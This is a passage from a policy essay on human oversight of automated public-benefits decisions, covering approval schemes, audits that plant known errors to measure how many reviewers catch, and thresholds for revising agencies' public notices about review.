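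The agency first has to show that the algorithm is suitable. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help where rigorous research shows a benefit |
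| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |

Ana's income test needs little discretion, but the software isn't trustworthy because it counts repayments as income. If the agency fixed and tested the software, her claim would move to the top left. A decision about whether to cancel a father's payment despite his family's circumstances belongs on the right.

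If officials are to make decisions with an algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green would start with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then test the officials who will use the algorithm. The agency could adopt it only if these tests suggested that it improved decisions and that officials could oversee it as intended. The agency would then keep monitoring how officials used it, because judges' use of risk scores has shifted over time.

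Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. National agencies could use a process like the one for US federal regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

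The plan's main advantage is that it reverses the burden of proof. Officials could no longer answer doubts about a tool by saying that a human makes the final decision. The plan also has drawbacks. If a tool would cut errors from 5% to 1.5% of 100,000 claims, a year's wait for approval could mean 3,500 extra wrong proposals. Officials may also check more carefully in a laboratory than they do when they have a backlog. The initial evidence could be out of date within a few years, so monitoring is as important as approval.

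Following either of two guides from 2025 would put part of this into practice. *Rethinking the Loop* is by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which campaign for people who use public benefits. *Automated Decision-making*, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman published in March with help from the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department, updates a 2007 guide for Australian agencies.

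The Australian guide is stronger on law and record-keeping. It covers whether a statute authorises automation, whether each programmed rule matches its source in legislation, and whether the system produces an audit trail that users can't alter. It advises agencies to plan, before they switch the system on, how they will find and fix large-scale errors. It also recommends testing the system with "known outcome" scenarios, which are cases where the agency already knows the right answer. These scenarios test the software, so a system could pass them without the agency learning whether its reviewers catch errors.

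*Rethinking the Loop* focuses more on the reviewers. Besides its advice on time and powers, it recommends that agencies track when staff intervene, avoid rewarding speed, and investigate any sudden drop in how often staff overrule the software. It also recommends regular public reports on how the system works in practice and a formal role for claimants in overseeing it.

Neither guide has much force. The Australian checklist is not mandatory and has no item on publishing override rates or time per file. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research doesn't show concretely which techniques suit benefits programs. Their warning sign, a sudden drop in the override rate, would also miss a slow decline. For example, a rate that falls by a tenth every year more than halves in seven years.

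### An audit with planted errors

Someone independent of the reviewers and their managers should check whether review works. They can re-examine live files that reviewers left unchanged, as the German auditors did. This finds real errors, but slowly when errors are rare. If 0.6% of the files are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about three. Alternatively, they can plant errors in the files, so that they already know where each one is.

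The audit could work like this:

1. The auditor takes closed claims that experts have verified and gives each one a fictitious claimant.
2. In 100 of them, she changes something so that the software's proposal is wrong. She might add a $300 repayment for tools to a payslip and to the payroll total.
3. She mixes these files into the ordinary queue over several months.
4. She records what the reviewers do and intercepts the files before the agency sends a letter or a payment.

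Similar tests are routine elsewhere. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but withholds from them. The ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping" as an option, which means giving human reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree.

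Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of the 100 wrong files. With a sample of that size, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Suppose too that they override 0.9% of live cases and that every override is correct. Then:

share of outputs that were wrong = 0.9% ÷ 0.60 = 1.5%

share of outputs that were wrong and got through = 1.5% − 0.9% = 0.6%

For every 100,000 cases they review, the possible catch rates give these results:

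| Catch rate | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| 60% | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| 70% | about 1,290 | 900 | about 390 |

Even this rough range is far more informative than the override rate alone, which left open whether 100 errors or 4,100 reached the public. But the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.** Gan and Gan stress that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds planted. If real errors are half as easy to catch, 3% of outputs were wrong and 2.1% got through. Drawing the errors from past appeals would help.
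- **Reviewers work as they normally do.** Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The same reviewers should also handle the planted and live files, under the same time limits.
- **Every live override is correct.** If a third of them were mistakes, the software's error rate was only 1%, and 0.4% of outputs were wrong and got through. The reviewers also introduced errors in another 0.3%, so 0.7% of final decisions were wrong.
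- **The results are independent.** If one careless reviewer happened to get 40 of the planted files, the interval should be wider.

The auditor should plant correct files as well, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors. Gan and Gan combine the two results in a sensitivity index, d′, which is z(share of wrong files caught) minus z(share of correct files rejected), where z converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve. A team that catches 60% of wrong files and rejects 5% of correct ones scores about 1.9. A team that catches 80% and rejects 20% scores about 1.7, so it catches more errors mainly because it rejects more files overall. With 100 wrong and 100 correct files, the standard error of each score is roughly 0.2 to 0.25, which is too large to show a real difference between these teams.

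In the worked example, reviewers override only 0.9% of live cases. They must therefore reject fewer than 1% of correct ones, a rate too low for the auditor to measure well with 100 planted files. Re-examining a few hundred of the live overrides would be easier.

An agency that repeated the audit every year would get direct evidence of whether its reviewers were getting worse at catching errors, which most records don't provide. The audit would have to be larger, because a fall from 60 to 50 catches in 100 could easily be chance. Detecting a fall of that size reliably takes nearly 400 wrong files each year. If each file takes an hour to prepare and ten minutes to review, the audit would take about 460 hours, less than 5% of the 10,000 hours the agency spends on review.

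Planted errors may improve reviews as well as measure their quality. If real errors have become rare, one planted error a day would give a reviewer a reason to keep opening payslips, but it would take up one of her 40 daily files.

### When the notice has to change

An agency could also use these measurements to keep its statements about human review accurate. Each year it could publish, for each kind of decision, the share of cases it referred to officials, the share of those that officials changed, the median time they spent on each file, and any audit result from that year. It would also set limits for these figures in advance and revise its notice when a figure passed one.

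Suppose an agency's website states, "Officers check about three in ten claims before we decide." Its figures might change like this:

| Measure | When it wrote the notice | Four years later | Limit | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral share | 30% | 18% | Below 25% | Correct the number in the notice |
| Override rate | 2% | 1.2% | Below 1.5% | Find out why within three months |
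| Median time per file | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | Below 7 minutes | State the new time, and audit the reviews |
| Planted errors caught | 60% | 41% | Below 50% | Stop saying that officers "check" claims |

The new notice might read, "Officers look at fewer than two in ten claims, usually for about four minutes. In our latest test they missed more than half of the errors." Few agencies would want to publish that, so the limits would give them a reason to fix the reviews first.

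A fall in the override rate leads to an investigation rather than a reworded notice, because better software and worse review can both cause it. The agency compares each year's figure with the figure from the year it wrote the notice, so the limits can catch a slow decline even when the rate changes little from one year to the next. The limits also have to allow for chance. If officials review 10,000 cases and override 2%, the rate could vary by about 0.3 percentage points from year to year without any real change.

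If an agency removes its officials' power to override automated decisions, as happened in Australian aged care, it should correct its notices before the change takes effect rather than wait for annual figures. Individual letters need no limits if the agency generates them from the log of each case. If the log doesn't show anyone opening Ana's payslip, the agency can tell her in the letter that nobody opened it.

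In the UK, a figure that passes a limit could also affect people's legal rights. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's early view that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions may legally count as solely automated. If so, the agency would have to give claimants the Article 22C safeguards as well as correct its website.

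Some governments already have parts of this scheme. Germany regularly publishes the share of tax assessments that it fully automates, which gives the referral share. Canada requires agencies to review their published assessments on a schedule. But none of the Australian, European or North American disclosure rules described earlier requires an agency to publish all three annual figures or to base the wording of its notices on them. Where figures on overrides or review times have come out, a campaign group or a lawyer has often had to extract them.

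Publishing review times and override rates would tempt managers to raise the figures without improving the reviews. Staff could leave files open without reading them, or override a few low-stakes results each week. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is harder to fake, provided that the agency doesn't choose the errors itself.

### Ending some reviews openly

An audit may show that a review isn't worth keeping. In the worked example, reviewing 100,000 cases for ten minutes each, at $10 per review, costs $1 million and corrects 900 errors, or about $1,100 per correction. If developers then cut the error rate to 0.1%, reviewers who still catch 60% of errors correct only 60, at nearly $17,000 each. That exceeds the $2,000 of harm assumed earlier for a wrong refusal.

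In a case like this, the agency should probably end the routine reviews and announce that it has done so. Green's scheme allows mainly or solely automated decisions where little discretion is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. Under the EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention, lower-risk uses may likewise justify lighter oversight. The $1 million would pay for more than 16,000 hours of work on appeals, enough to spend three hours on each of about 5,500 cases.

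If an agency ends the reviews openly, it also has to change its letters to say, for example, "A computer program decided your claim. No officer checked it. If you ask, an officer will look at it from the beginning." The agency also needs legal authority to automate the decision, and must meet the duties that follow. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK law written with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that the duty to explain the logic and consequences of automated decisions may deter organisations from using their new freedom to automate. An agency might find it easier to keep an official who signs everything, so regulators have good reason to check what such officials do.

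Agencies could abuse this argument. If managers cut reviews to 20 seconds and an audit then finds that reviewers catch almost nothing, the managers can claim that human review is useless, even though they have tested only 20-second reviews. Before ending a review, an agency should test it with reviewers who have enough time, the full file and the power to change the result. It may also need to keep the review for the people a mistake would hurt most.

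The agency will also need people who can take over if the software starts making new mistakes. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped maintaining its staff's skills. An organisation with a weaker checker and better-practised staff still catches 75%. An agency that ends routine review could keep a small team deciding a random sample of claims from scratch, to stay in practice and to find out when the software is no longer good enough to run without routine review.
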